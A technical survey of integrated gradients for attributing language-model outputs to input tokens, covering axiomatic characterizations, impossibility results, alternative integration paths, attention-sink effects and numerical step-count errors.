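It's hard to call the ½ an error. Unlike the comma, each clue matters at some real input, because adding it when the other is absent raises the output from 0 to 1. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, and half each is a reasonable way to divide that drop. But it would be a mistake to read the score as the effect of removing one clue.

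Sharing credit in this way can also give a minor token the highest score in a map. Suppose a prompt contains ten copies of the clue, any one of which is enough to add 1 to the output, and a comma that separately adds 0.2. Each copy gets 0.1 and the comma gets 0.2, the highest score. Removing the comma lowers the output from 1.2 to 1, while removing all ten copies lowers it to 0.2. The scores are right, but a reader has to add up the copies' scores to see that the clue matters more than the comma.

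### Is integrated gradients the only method that fits?

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) made two claims, both false as stated, to argue that integrated gradients is the only method with the right properties. The first is that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that, among path methods, only the straight line used by integrated gradients preserves symmetry. If both claims were true, one might accept an occasional odd score because no other method would have all these properties.

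Lerma and Lucas (2021) gave the counterexample to the symmetry claim in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. The symmetry axiom applies only when two variables have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They therefore constructed a path that is straight in those cases and bends in the others, by an amount that depends on how far apart the values are. It satisfies the axiom even though it isn't always straight. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

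Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. The 2017 paper assumed only that the function is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up the slopes gives 0 instead of 1. A second problem arises with max(x, y), the larger of two inputs, which has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line x = y. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along that line, so the attributions are undefined. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous (their steepness has an upper limit) and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks can meet these stricter conditions.

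The claim about path methods rested on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and no share is negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that the theorem fails without those restrictions. Its counterexample uses the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and a path that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The first variable gets a score of 1 on the way across, and the second gets −1 on the way down, even though it is 0 in both the baseline and the input. This path satisfies all four axioms, but Friedman's theorem allows only paths on which each variable moves in one direction.

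The same paper excludes such detours by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as any variable moves from its baseline value towards its real value, no attribution may be negative. Every method that satisfies this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy is an average over paths without detours, at least for smooth functions and, under some technical conditions, for common networks.

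In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then give four sets of axioms that each single out the straight line. One set keeps symmetry and adds that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions. The added axiom forces the path to have the same shape for all inputs. Symmetry makes the path straight when the values are equal, so it must be straight for all inputs, which rules out the path that Lerma and Lucas constructed.

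Another set of axioms combines proportionality with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and the rule about units. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's share must be proportional to its value. That makes sense for investors who put money into one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning. A third set requires that if one input's slope is never greater than another's, even in a different model, its attribution per unit of change must not be greater either.

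The remaining characterization starts from products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients splits the credit in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets 100/101 and x₂ gets 1/101, whereas the Shapley value gives each a half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the uneven split fairer. For smooth functions, integrated gradients is the only method that follows this proportional rule and satisfies a continuity condition.

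The exponent rule also explains the comma's score. F expands to x₁ + 6x₁x₂ − 6x₁²x₂. The rule splits the 6 evenly, 3 and 3, but splits the −6 two to one, giving −4 to "France" and −2 to the comma. With the initial 1 for "France", the totals are 0 for "France" and 1 for the comma. At real inputs x₁² equals x₁, so the last two terms always cancel. The comma gets credit only because the rule treats x₁² and x₁ differently.

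The repaired results are sound, but they don't make integrated gradients the right method for every purpose. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best method is unlikely. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes curved paths, still cites the 2017 theorem for the old claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry for any function.

### What a score can't tell you about the model

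*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what someone can infer from attributions about how a model's output changes when one feature moves slightly from its real value, such as whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. The paper covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. This property follows from the 2017 versions of the linearity and dummy axioms.

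The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the small range of values the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks meet the second condition if they are large enough.

Two models with a single input each show why the inference fails. The real input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values from 0.9 to 1.1. Model A outputs its input, x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then outputs 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both. But within the range the user asks about, raising the input raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

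Models with the same local behaviour can also get different attributions. Models C and D both behave exactly like A between 0.9 and 1.1. C outputs −6 at the baseline, which makes its attribution 7, while D outputs 1 there, which makes its attribution 0 even though its output responds to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the family has that behaviour and that number as its attribution.

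No rule based only on the attribution can therefore reliably tell rising models from falling ones. The rule's worst-case chance of being right on a rising model, plus its worst-case chance of being right on a falling model, can't exceed 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, though attributions are commonly read both ways. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

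Bilodeau and colleagues rule out a general guarantee for conclusions that people draw from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim. Some methods, including integrated gradients, are both complete and linear.

The theorem also describes the worst case over a large family of models, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used each method's attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model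 around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

None of these experiments used text, and the main results concern changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. Removing a token is a much larger change, and if removal means setting the token's embedding to the baseline, the theorem doesn't cover it. The attribution equals the effect of this removal when the inputs don't interact. But tokens in a language model do interact, and the comma example shows that the attribution can then be wrong about removal too.

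Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. For a single feature, their formula gives about five runs to detect over 90% of cases in which a change of up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and they estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. Both figures assume a limit on how sharply the model's output can change with its input. Simple gradients need less computation and are provably reliable for sufficiently small changes, but swapping one word for another is too large a change for that guarantee to apply.

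### The case for a decent method

The AI safety organization Apollo Research came to a more favourable view while looking for a way to measure how strongly features in one layer of a network affect features in the next. Its post *Interpretability* defends integrated gradients as "a decent attribution method". The post starts from implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity, then adds a fifth axiom about changes of coordinates. If the axes are rotated so that the layer's activation vector lies along one of them, that axis must get all the credit.

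The reasoning is that a hidden layer has no natural set of axes, so a result shouldn't depend on which axes the researcher chooses. A curved path leaves the line between the baseline and the activation, so it can assign credit to directions in which the activation is zero. Only the straight path avoids this for every function. But the proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem, so it has the gap that non-decreasing positivity was introduced to close.

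The fifth axiom doesn't determine how to divide the credit between "France" and the comma. If we turn the axes so that one points from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives that axis the full credit of 1, as required, but that credit still has to be divided between the two tokens. Unlike the features of a hidden layer, tokens also have boundaries that are given in advance. An axis that mixes numbers from two tokens' embeddings is of little use to someone who wants a score for each token.

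Researchers at Apollo Research met a related problem. One of them notes in the comments on the post that, for a single input, the direction that mattered is trivially that of the activation vector. They therefore combine attributions over many inputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The combined scores no longer satisfy completeness, but the researchers found them workable in practice.

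One commenter rejects completeness, doubts that any sensible method could satisfy it, and sees no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. The person replying says that scores without some such constraint hardly count as attributions, but is "not particularly confident" and says the post's modest title reflects that. The two may have different goals. Completeness is necessary for dividing up a total but not for finding out what would happen without a token, and in the case of the two clues it makes that harder to find out.

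Integrated gradients is slower than ablation for a single connection, but faster for measuring all the connections between two layers, as Apollo Research wanted to do. With 1,000 features in each layer, ablating every connection separately takes a million forward runs, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about 50,000 forward and backward runs. For a short prompt with one output to explain, ablation is faster. Removing each of 30 tokens in turn takes 30 forward runs, plus one for the full prompt, which is less computation than 50 integration steps.

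## How the path leads through inputs the model never met

In the comma example, the misplaced credit came from a term that is zero on all real text but non-zero at points between the baseline and the input. In a language model, almost all the gradients that the method averages come from such points.

### Vectors that belong to no word

Each point on the path is a list of vectors, one per token. With a zero baseline, the vectors at a fraction α of the way along the path are the token embeddings multiplied by α. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the midpoint consists of half the embedding of "The", half the embedding of "capital" and so on. Half the embedding of "France" is very unlikely to be the embedding of another token.

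Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far such points lie from real words. For each of the m points w¹ to wᵐ on a word's path, they find the nearest embedding v in the vocabulary V, and then average the distances:

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \min_{v \in V} \mathrm{dist}(w^k, v)$$

This word-approximation error would be 0 if every point were a real word. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it averaged 0.344 on sentences from film reviews. The figure means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing paths.

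Integrated gradients also interpolates all inputs at once, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the blended words can form a sentence whose meaning is unclear or differs from the original. For example, suppose the input is "The film was not good", and the model responds to "good" from α = 0.3 but to "not" only from α = 0.7. Between those points, it computes roughly what it would for "The film was good", and the gradients from that stretch are included in the explanation of a negative review.

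### Every point counts the same

With m integration steps, the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each gradient has the same weight, 1/m, no matter how little its point resembles text. Suppose there are 20 points and each token has a single embedding number, which goes from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradient for "The" is 40 at the first point and 0 at the other 19, so "The" scores 40/20 = 2. The gradient for "France" is 0 at the first ten points and 2 at the last ten, so "France" scores 20/20 = 1 and ranks below "The" because of a single point near the baseline.

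Giving less weight to the early points would break completeness. If the output changes a lot near the baseline, the attributions must include that change.

### From the first tokens to "Columbia"

Liu and colleagues looked at individual points on the path in their LLaMA-3.2 example, where they expected "Columbia" to drive the logit of "liberal". They used a zero baseline and 20 evenly spaced points, and plotted the length of each token's gradient at several positions.

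At α of about 0.01, the gradients were concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell off roughly exponentially with position. They were also large, so this part of the path dominated the average. At intermediate positions, a function word such as "and" often had the largest gradient. The map resembled the expected one, with "Columbia" standing out, only as α approached 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly for language models, while requiring about 20 times the computation of a single gradient.

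This example uses one prompt on one small model. At α = 1 the gradient is by definition the plain gradient, and Liu and colleagues' preferred map for this prompt is the plain gradient's length. Agreement at the end of the path therefore checks the calculation but isn't evidence that "Columbia" mattered. Liu and colleagues' ablation benchmark gives broader support, with one clear exception, but the favourable result from Nguyen and colleagues conflicts with it.

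A long gradient contributes to the total attribution only if it points partly along the path, and a plot of gradient lengths doesn't show direction. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that the gradient's length in an image classifier was about ten times the slope along the path.

### Why gradients grow near zero

Part of the explanation may be a standard component of Llama-type models. Before each attention layer, RMSNorm divides a token's vector by its root mean square, rms(x), and multiplies the result by learned scale factors γ. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove that a gradient passing back through this step grows by at most a factor of

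$$\frac{\lVert \gamma \rVert_\infty}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where the numerator is the largest scale factor in absolute value. A smaller vector therefore allows a larger gradient.

A function of two embedding numbers shows the effect:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_2}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

This function depends only on the direction of the vector. At the real input (1, 1), the gradient is (−0.354, 0.354), with a length of 0.5. At (0.1, 0.1), a tenth of the way along the path, it is (−3.54, 3.54), with a length of 5. Yet the output is the same at both points, and the two components cancel in the signed sum. A heatmap of lengths would show a high score for a token that did not change the output along this part of the path.

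The cancellation stops when x is very close to zero, because the formula for rms(x) includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, a single number normalized as x/√(x² + 0.0001) is 0 at x = 0, 0.995 at x = 0.1, and almost exactly 1 at x = 1. Nearly all of the change comes in the first tenth of the path, where every other token in the prompt is also close to zero. In that region, even a signed score can reflect how the network handles nearly empty input.

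### Why the first tokens get the credit

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the units that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a common explanation is that a head with nothing useful to add puts its weight on a token that has little effect on the head's output.

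An ordinary word such as "The" can become a sink by coming first, even without a special start marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) finds that models trained without the marker still form a sink at the first token, though a slightly weaker one. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the 16th token. In Llama-2-7B, the measure of the sink at the first position fell only from 0.932 to 0.918, and the marker also attracted attention in its new place.

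Gradients flow back along the same connections as attention. Each attention head combines vectors called values, and Chen and colleagues show that the gradient for the value at position s is

$$\nabla_{v_s} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

Here 𝓛 is the training loss, a_ts is the attention from token t to token s, and g_t is the gradient arriving at position t. Suppose 100 later tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.5 and another early token a weight of 0.005. If the same gradient g arrives at each of the 100 later positions, the first token's value receives a total gradient of 50g and the other early token's value receives 0.5g.

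Chen and colleagues measured this concentration in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. At the input to the attention layers, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found this amplification in the same middle-to-late layers as the attention sink, and much less of it in a model that adds a gate to the output of attention.

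These measurements use real text and no path. *ICE* (2026), which tests attributions on several language models, also reports gradient scores that ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest and gave the relevant content little or no credit.

On real text, however, the first token's internal activations often become extremely large, and RMSNorm then shrinks these gradients before they reach earlier layers. Blends near a zero baseline may not produce such large activations, in which case more of the gradient would reach the first token's embedding. This is a conjecture, since Chen and colleagues didn't measure blended inputs.

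Near a zero baseline, the first token may have an advantage even without a learned attention sink. In the equations for Llama-type models, all-zero vectors make each token attend equally to itself and every earlier token. With four tokens, the last position therefore averages all four in one layer, giving each a 25% share. In a second layer, it averages positions that are already averages of themselves and earlier tokens, so the shares, from first token to last, become 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. After three layers, they are 72%, 20%, 6% and 2%.

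This calculation leaves out the learned matrices and the connections that carry each vector past the attention layer unchanged, but it still produces the kind of decay that Liu and colleagues observed and attributed to attention sinks. Part of that decay could therefore come from the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones.

### Paths that avoid steep slopes

Kapishnikov and colleagues saw a similar problem in images, where irrelevant pixels had high gradients along the straight path. Their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, uses the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it takes the pixels that haven't reached their real values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients. It repeats this until every pixel has reached its real value.

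This method corrects the attributions in the comma example. At (0, 0), the gradient is 1 for "France" and 0 for the comma, so the method moves the comma first. The comma's gradient stays at 0 throughout that move, so it gets no credit. "France" then moves from 0 to 1 and gets the full score of 1.

Choosing the smallest gradient can also take credit away from an input that matters. Let x₁ stand for "France" and x₂ for "capital", and let

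$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + 0.1x_1$$

At (0, 0), the gradient is 0.1 for "France" and 0 for "capital", so "capital" moves first and receives no credit. "France" then receives all 1.1. Yet removing "capital" from the full input lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.1. The straight path gives 0.6 to "France" and 0.5 to "capital", a split that is easier to defend.

Guided Integrated Gradients keeps completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, and Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove symmetry for it. It doesn't keep linearity, because two functions can have different paths. A map for the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit may therefore differ from the "Paris" map minus the "Rome" map. Each step also depends on the one before, so a computer can't process all the points for one input in parallel.

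The guided path gave mixed results on images until Kapishnikov and colleagues limited how far it could stray from the straight line. They scored how well each map located objects or lesions that people had marked, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. On ImageNet photographs with the Inception model, the score rose from 0.655 for the straight path to 0.712 for the guided one. On retina scans, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the guided path through 20 points on the straight line raised the retina score to 0.863. They left text to future work.

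Later methods for images have changed the path in other ways. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) draws the path through the internal space of an image-generating network, so that the intermediate points look more like real images. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* looks for the path that avoids high gradients as far as possible. It adds an axiom that the attributions must not cancel:

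$$\sum_i |A_i(x)| = |F(x) - F(x')|$$

Here A_i is the attribution of input i. The paper argues that its path is the only one that satisfies this axiom, but for some functions no path satisfies it. In the earlier linear example, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, the gradients are the same everywhere, so every path gives attributions of 6 and −2. Their absolute values add up to 8, while the output changes by 4. Prompts often contain both words that count for an answer and words that count against it, so an axiom that rules out cancellation seems poorly suited to text.

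### Paths that stay close to words

Sanyal and Ren's method, Discretized Integrated Gradients, replaces the straight line with a series of points near real words. It works backwards from the word to the baseline, first choosing an anchor from the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. If any of the anchor's numbers lie outside the range between the word and the baseline, the method replaces each with the word's own number, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline. The adjusted vector is the next point on the path, and the search starts again from the anchor.

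One rule for choosing the anchor picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other picks the neighbour with the most values already in range. Under both, the path doesn't depend on the model's output, so the method keeps linearity as well as completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. The path is no longer straight, so symmetry isn't guaranteed.

The new path stayed closer to words, and in DistilBERT the word-approximation error fell from 0.344 to 0.227. Sanyal and Ren tested three models from the BERT family on three sets of film reviews, mainly by removing the top-scoring 20% of words and measuring the change in the prediction. Their method beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and review set.

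It is less clear that closeness to words was the reason. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between the word-approximation error and one of the main test scores averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. Random anchors from the whole vocabulary also did well. On IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, the straight path scored −0.446, random anchors −0.834 and the best version −0.878, where lower is better.

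A path that moves from neighbour to neighbour can also take a long detour. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, therefore start with evenly spaced points on the straight line. They look for words near each point, choose one as an anchor using either of Sanyal and Ren's two rules, and adjust it as Sanyal and Ren do. Their method satisfies the same axioms as the earlier one.

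In practice, both methods satisfy completeness only loosely. Sinha Roy and Kundu report median completeness gaps of 15% to 31% for their version and 30% to 110% for Sanyal and Ren's. At 110%, the error is larger than the total the scores are supposed to add up to.

### One word at a time

Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients deals with the other problem, that all the words change together. It keeps the rest of the sentence as it is and moves one word from the baseline to its real embedding. It then does the same for the next word. Each word has its own baseline, x̄⁽ⁱ⁾, which is the full sentence with only word i replaced. Completeness holds for each word separately:

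$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{(i)})$$

The index j runs over the numbers in word i's embedding. The right-hand side is the effect of ablating the word. The method computes 50 gradients per word to approximate this effect, but running the model once with the word replaced gives it exactly. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their ranking. The integration is useful only for finding how the effect divides among the numbers in the word's embedding.

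The method therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of ablation. In the comma example, it correctly gives 1 to "France" and 0 to the comma. In the example with two copies of one clue, it gives both copies 0, because either copy is enough on its own. The scores no longer add up to the difference between the full sentence and a fully blank one. On BERT, the average gap from that total was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for the straight path.

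Sequential Integrated Gradients keeps dummy and implementation invariance but not symmetry. Symmetry can fail for individual embedding values in different words, because each value moves together with the rest of its own word. Two identical, interchangeable whole words must still get the same score, because replacing either one gives the same output. Enguehard is therefore wrong to argue in the appendix that their scores can differ.

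Enguehard compared the methods on the same models and reviews as Sanyal and Ren, but used a trained mask token as the baseline. The table combines these results with Sinha Roy and Kundu's, which use the same kind of baseline. It lists log-odds scores (lower is better) on SST2 film-review sentences after the top 20% of words are blanked out.

| Path | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −1.96 | −0.98 |
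| Discretized | −1.69 | −0.78 |
| Uniform Discretized | −1.65 | −1.02 |
| Sequential | −2.02 | −1.19 |

With this baseline, the straight line beat Discretized Integrated Gradients on both models, and on this measure it did so in all nine of Enguehard's combinations. Sinha Roy and Kundu report clearly better results than the straight line, but their straight-line score for DistilBERT is the same −0.950 that Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the baseline rather than the path.

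Sequential Integrated Gradients did best in the table, but the test favours it, because its scores measure the effect of replacing one word and the test measures the similar effect of blanking out several. The method is also slow, because its computation grows with the number of words. Enguehard needed about five days on one GPU to explain BERT's or RoBERTa's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews.

### What this means for current models

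The three text methods were developed on models from the BERT family, which process a whole sentence in both directions. The first token has its special role in current chat models, which process text from left to right. Enguehard suggests adapting the sequential method to such models by keeping earlier tokens fixed and masking later ones, but tested only BERT-family models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) runs the straight and discretized paths side by side on a BERT-type classifier.

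Newer comparisons on left-to-right models tend to include only the straight path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attribution methods on four models. In most tests that perturbed the input according to each method's scores, integrated gradients ranked third or fourth on GPT-J and Phi-3, but seventh or eighth on Llama-3.1-70B. On all four models, it ranked second to last at picking out the relevant part of a mixed paragraph. The comparison includes none of the alternative paths described above, so it doesn't show whether a different path would have helped.

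*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) keeps the straight path but fixes all attention weights at their values for the real prompt. The blended inputs then can't create their own attention pattern, and the authors found the scores more plausible. But the scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token, so the bias had moved from one end of the prompt to the other. Fixing the weights also changes the model being explained, so completeness no longer applies to the original model's output.

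For language models that fill in masked text, the mask token is a more natural starting point because it appears often in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says that integrated gradients on such a model follows a path of states the model was trained on. This is true only of the two ends, a mask and a word, because training doesn't include a vector that is half of each. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* instead interpolates between internal activations, from a run without the prompt to a run with it. The model produces the activations at both ends, but it may never produce the ones in between.

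## How the number of integration steps creates false scores

If the gradient changes sharply between two integration steps, the numerical sum can give a token a score that the exact formula would not. Making the steps small enough removes this kind of false score, but it is hard to know how small they need to be. The comma's score in the earlier example has a different cause, since it remains even with exact integration.

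### From an integral to a sum

Let gᵢ(α) be the dot product of the gradient for token i at position α and the change in the token's embedding. This is the token's integrand, and its average from 0 to 1 is the exact score. The sum given earlier is a right-endpoint sum. It divides the path into m intervals of width 1/m and averages the integrand at whichever end of each interval is closer to the real input. A left-endpoint sum uses the other end, and a midpoint sum uses the middle.

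Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, estimate the error of a left-endpoint sum over points α₀ to αₘ. They treat the integrand as a straight line within each interval, with slope g′. The sum treats it as flat, so it misses a triangle in each interval. The triangles' areas add up to an approximate limit on the error:

$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} |g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2$$

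With equal intervals, doubling the number of steps roughly halves this limit. But the estimate fails if the integrand has a spike narrower than an interval, because the spike can fall between two points and affect neither the sum nor the slopes. If a point lands on the spike, the sum treats the spike as being as wide as the whole interval. For example, a spike with a height of 100 and a width of 0.01 should add 1 to a token's score, but a 20-step sum adds either 0 or 5.

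### A correct total with wrong scores

Call the numerical error of token i's score eᵢ. The exact scores add up to the change in output, so subtracting that change from the computed total leaves only the errors:

$$\sum_i \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_i - \big[F(x) - F(x')\big] = \sum_i e_i$$

The tilde marks a computed score. The left-hand side is the completeness gap, so the gap equals the numerical error of the total. It does not limit the error in any single token's score. Swain and Singhi point out that positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the size of the gap is only a lower bound on the sum of the absolute errors.

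Suppose token A's integrand is +100 for α from 0.15 up to 0.16, −100 from 0.17 up to 0.18, and 0 elsewhere. The two spikes cancel, so A's true score is 0. With 10 steps, the right-endpoint sum samples α at multiples of 0.1, which miss both spikes, so the score is 0. With 20 steps, it samples the positive spike at 0.15 but not the negative one, so the score is 100/20 = 5. With 100 steps, it samples each spike once, and the score is 0.

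If token B has the opposite integrand, −100 where A has +100 and +100 where A has −100, then at 20 steps A scores +5 and B scores −5, although both true scores are 0. The errors cancel, so the completeness gap is 0. If a third token, C, has an integrand of 10 along the whole path, its score of 10 is correct and so is the total. A reader would still see A counting for the answer and B counting against it, although neither contributed.

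Opposite integrands like these can arise when the output depends on the difference between two inputs. For example, let

$$F(x_A, x_B) = (x_A - x_B)\,h\!\left(\frac{x_A + x_B}{2}\right)$$

where h has the two spikes described above. If both inputs go from 0 to 1, they are equal at every point of the path, so the output is always 0. Their gradients there are h(α) and −h(α). The output never changes, so checking it at more points can't reveal the spikes.

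A large gap proves that something is wrong, and Swain and Singhi argue that very inaccurate maps will have large gaps on average. But the gap tends to understate the total error. If 100 tokens each have an error of 0.1 with a random sign, the absolute errors add up to 10, while the gap is typically around 1.

Comparing each token's score at different step counts catches some of the errors that the gap misses. Token A's score drops from 5 at 20 steps to 0 at 40, so at least one of the two scores is wrong. But scores can agree across step counts and still be wrong. If a token's gradient has a single spike between 0.151 and 0.159 on the path, the token scores 0 at 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, because all four sums miss the spike. The gap reveals this error, because the output changes but no token gets credit for the change.

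### False scores in BERT and RoBERTa

In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured the completeness gap in the base and large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained differently. They trained the models to sort news articles into four topics, newsgroup posts into 20, and film reviews into positive and negative. For each combination of model and dataset, they computed the gap on 100 randomly chosen test texts, as a percentage of the change in output. They chose the baseline to make the model's output as even as possible across the classes.

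For BERT-large on the four news topics, over 60 of the 100 texts came within 5% of the correct total by 100 steps, and 98 did by 1,000. The other combinations were similar, with 95 to 100 texts coming within 5% by 1,000 steps. Across all twelve combinations, 14 of the 1,200 texts never came within 5%.

These counts are somewhat optimistic, because they record when the error first falls below 5%, and it can rise again. Makino and colleagues found texts whose error rose and fell sharply as they added steps. When they used the same number of steps for every text, some errors exceeded 100% even with more than 1,000 steps, and some exceeded 700% at 5,000. Errors that large may come partly from dividing by the change in output between the baseline and the text, which inflates the percentage when that change is small.

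They identify the same cause as in the example with tokens A and B. The gradient was close to zero for most of the path and changed sharply only in a few places, which differed from text to text. One text had its largest error at 270 steps and its smallest at 870. A plot of its gradients shows a large spike that the 870-step sum included and the 270-step sum missed.

When Makino and colleagues compared heatmaps made with a fixed number of steps to heatmaps made with enough steps, most tokens kept their scores, but a few changed a great deal, and some large scores vanished. Makino and colleagues infer that the integrands for tokens whose scores vanished swing between positive and negative values that should cancel over the whole path, as token A's do. They show only three texts, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

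If a heatmap is scaled to its strongest token, as Makino and colleagues' heatmaps were, a single false score can also distort how the other tokens appear. If a comma gets a false score of 5 and the word that matters has a correct score of 1, the comma gets the strongest colour and the word looks faint.

### Step counts since then

In 2017, before transformer language models, Sundararajan and colleagues advised using 20 to 300 steps. They also advised developers to check that the scores add up to within 5% of the correct total and to use more steps if they don't. People have tended to copy the number and skip the check. Makino and colleagues list five earlier text-classification studies that used between 10 and 1,000 steps, always setting the number for a whole model or dataset. Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number for each text until the error settles.

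Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used integrated gradients to find the five most important words behind a model's answer, then asked the model to revise its written explanation using those words. They tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The average gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so they used 500 steps for those models. The gap was more erratic for Qwen2.5-7B, so they used 1,000.

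These step counts are above the old range, but each model still gets only one, chosen from averages that can hide the few texts with very large errors. Wang and Atanasova also took the absolute value of each token's attribution before adding up the scores across the answer's tokens. Errors that might have cancelled then accumulate, so tokens A and B would both look important. We can't tell from their results whether this did any harm. After two rounds of revision, 36.8% of the explanations tested were unfaithful when the important words came from integrated gradients, compared with 37.5% when the model named them itself.

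In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attribute a classifier's uncertainty about an answer, measured from 0 to 1, to the words of a medical question. Their main method, Expected Gradients, starts from many reference prompts instead of one baseline and takes the gradient at random points on the paths. On four constructed test prompts, they checked whether the token ranking was stable and whether the scores added up to the correct total.

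The rankings were stable even when the totals were badly wrong. With a baseline of zero embeddings, the rankings from different numbers of samples had a median correlation of 0.984, but the median gap was 0.64, when the output can change by at most 1. With other prompts as references, the correlation was 0.995 and the gap was 0.065, still several times the limit of 0.01 that Achara and colleagues set. Two calculations can agree on a ranking because both miss the same steep stretch of the path.

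They then switched to ordinary integrated gradients with evenly spaced points. For one prompt with 128 references, they used 512 points for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients for one explanation. The average gap per reference fell to 0.004. They checked each reference separately before averaging, so that a positive error on one couldn't cancel a negative error on another.

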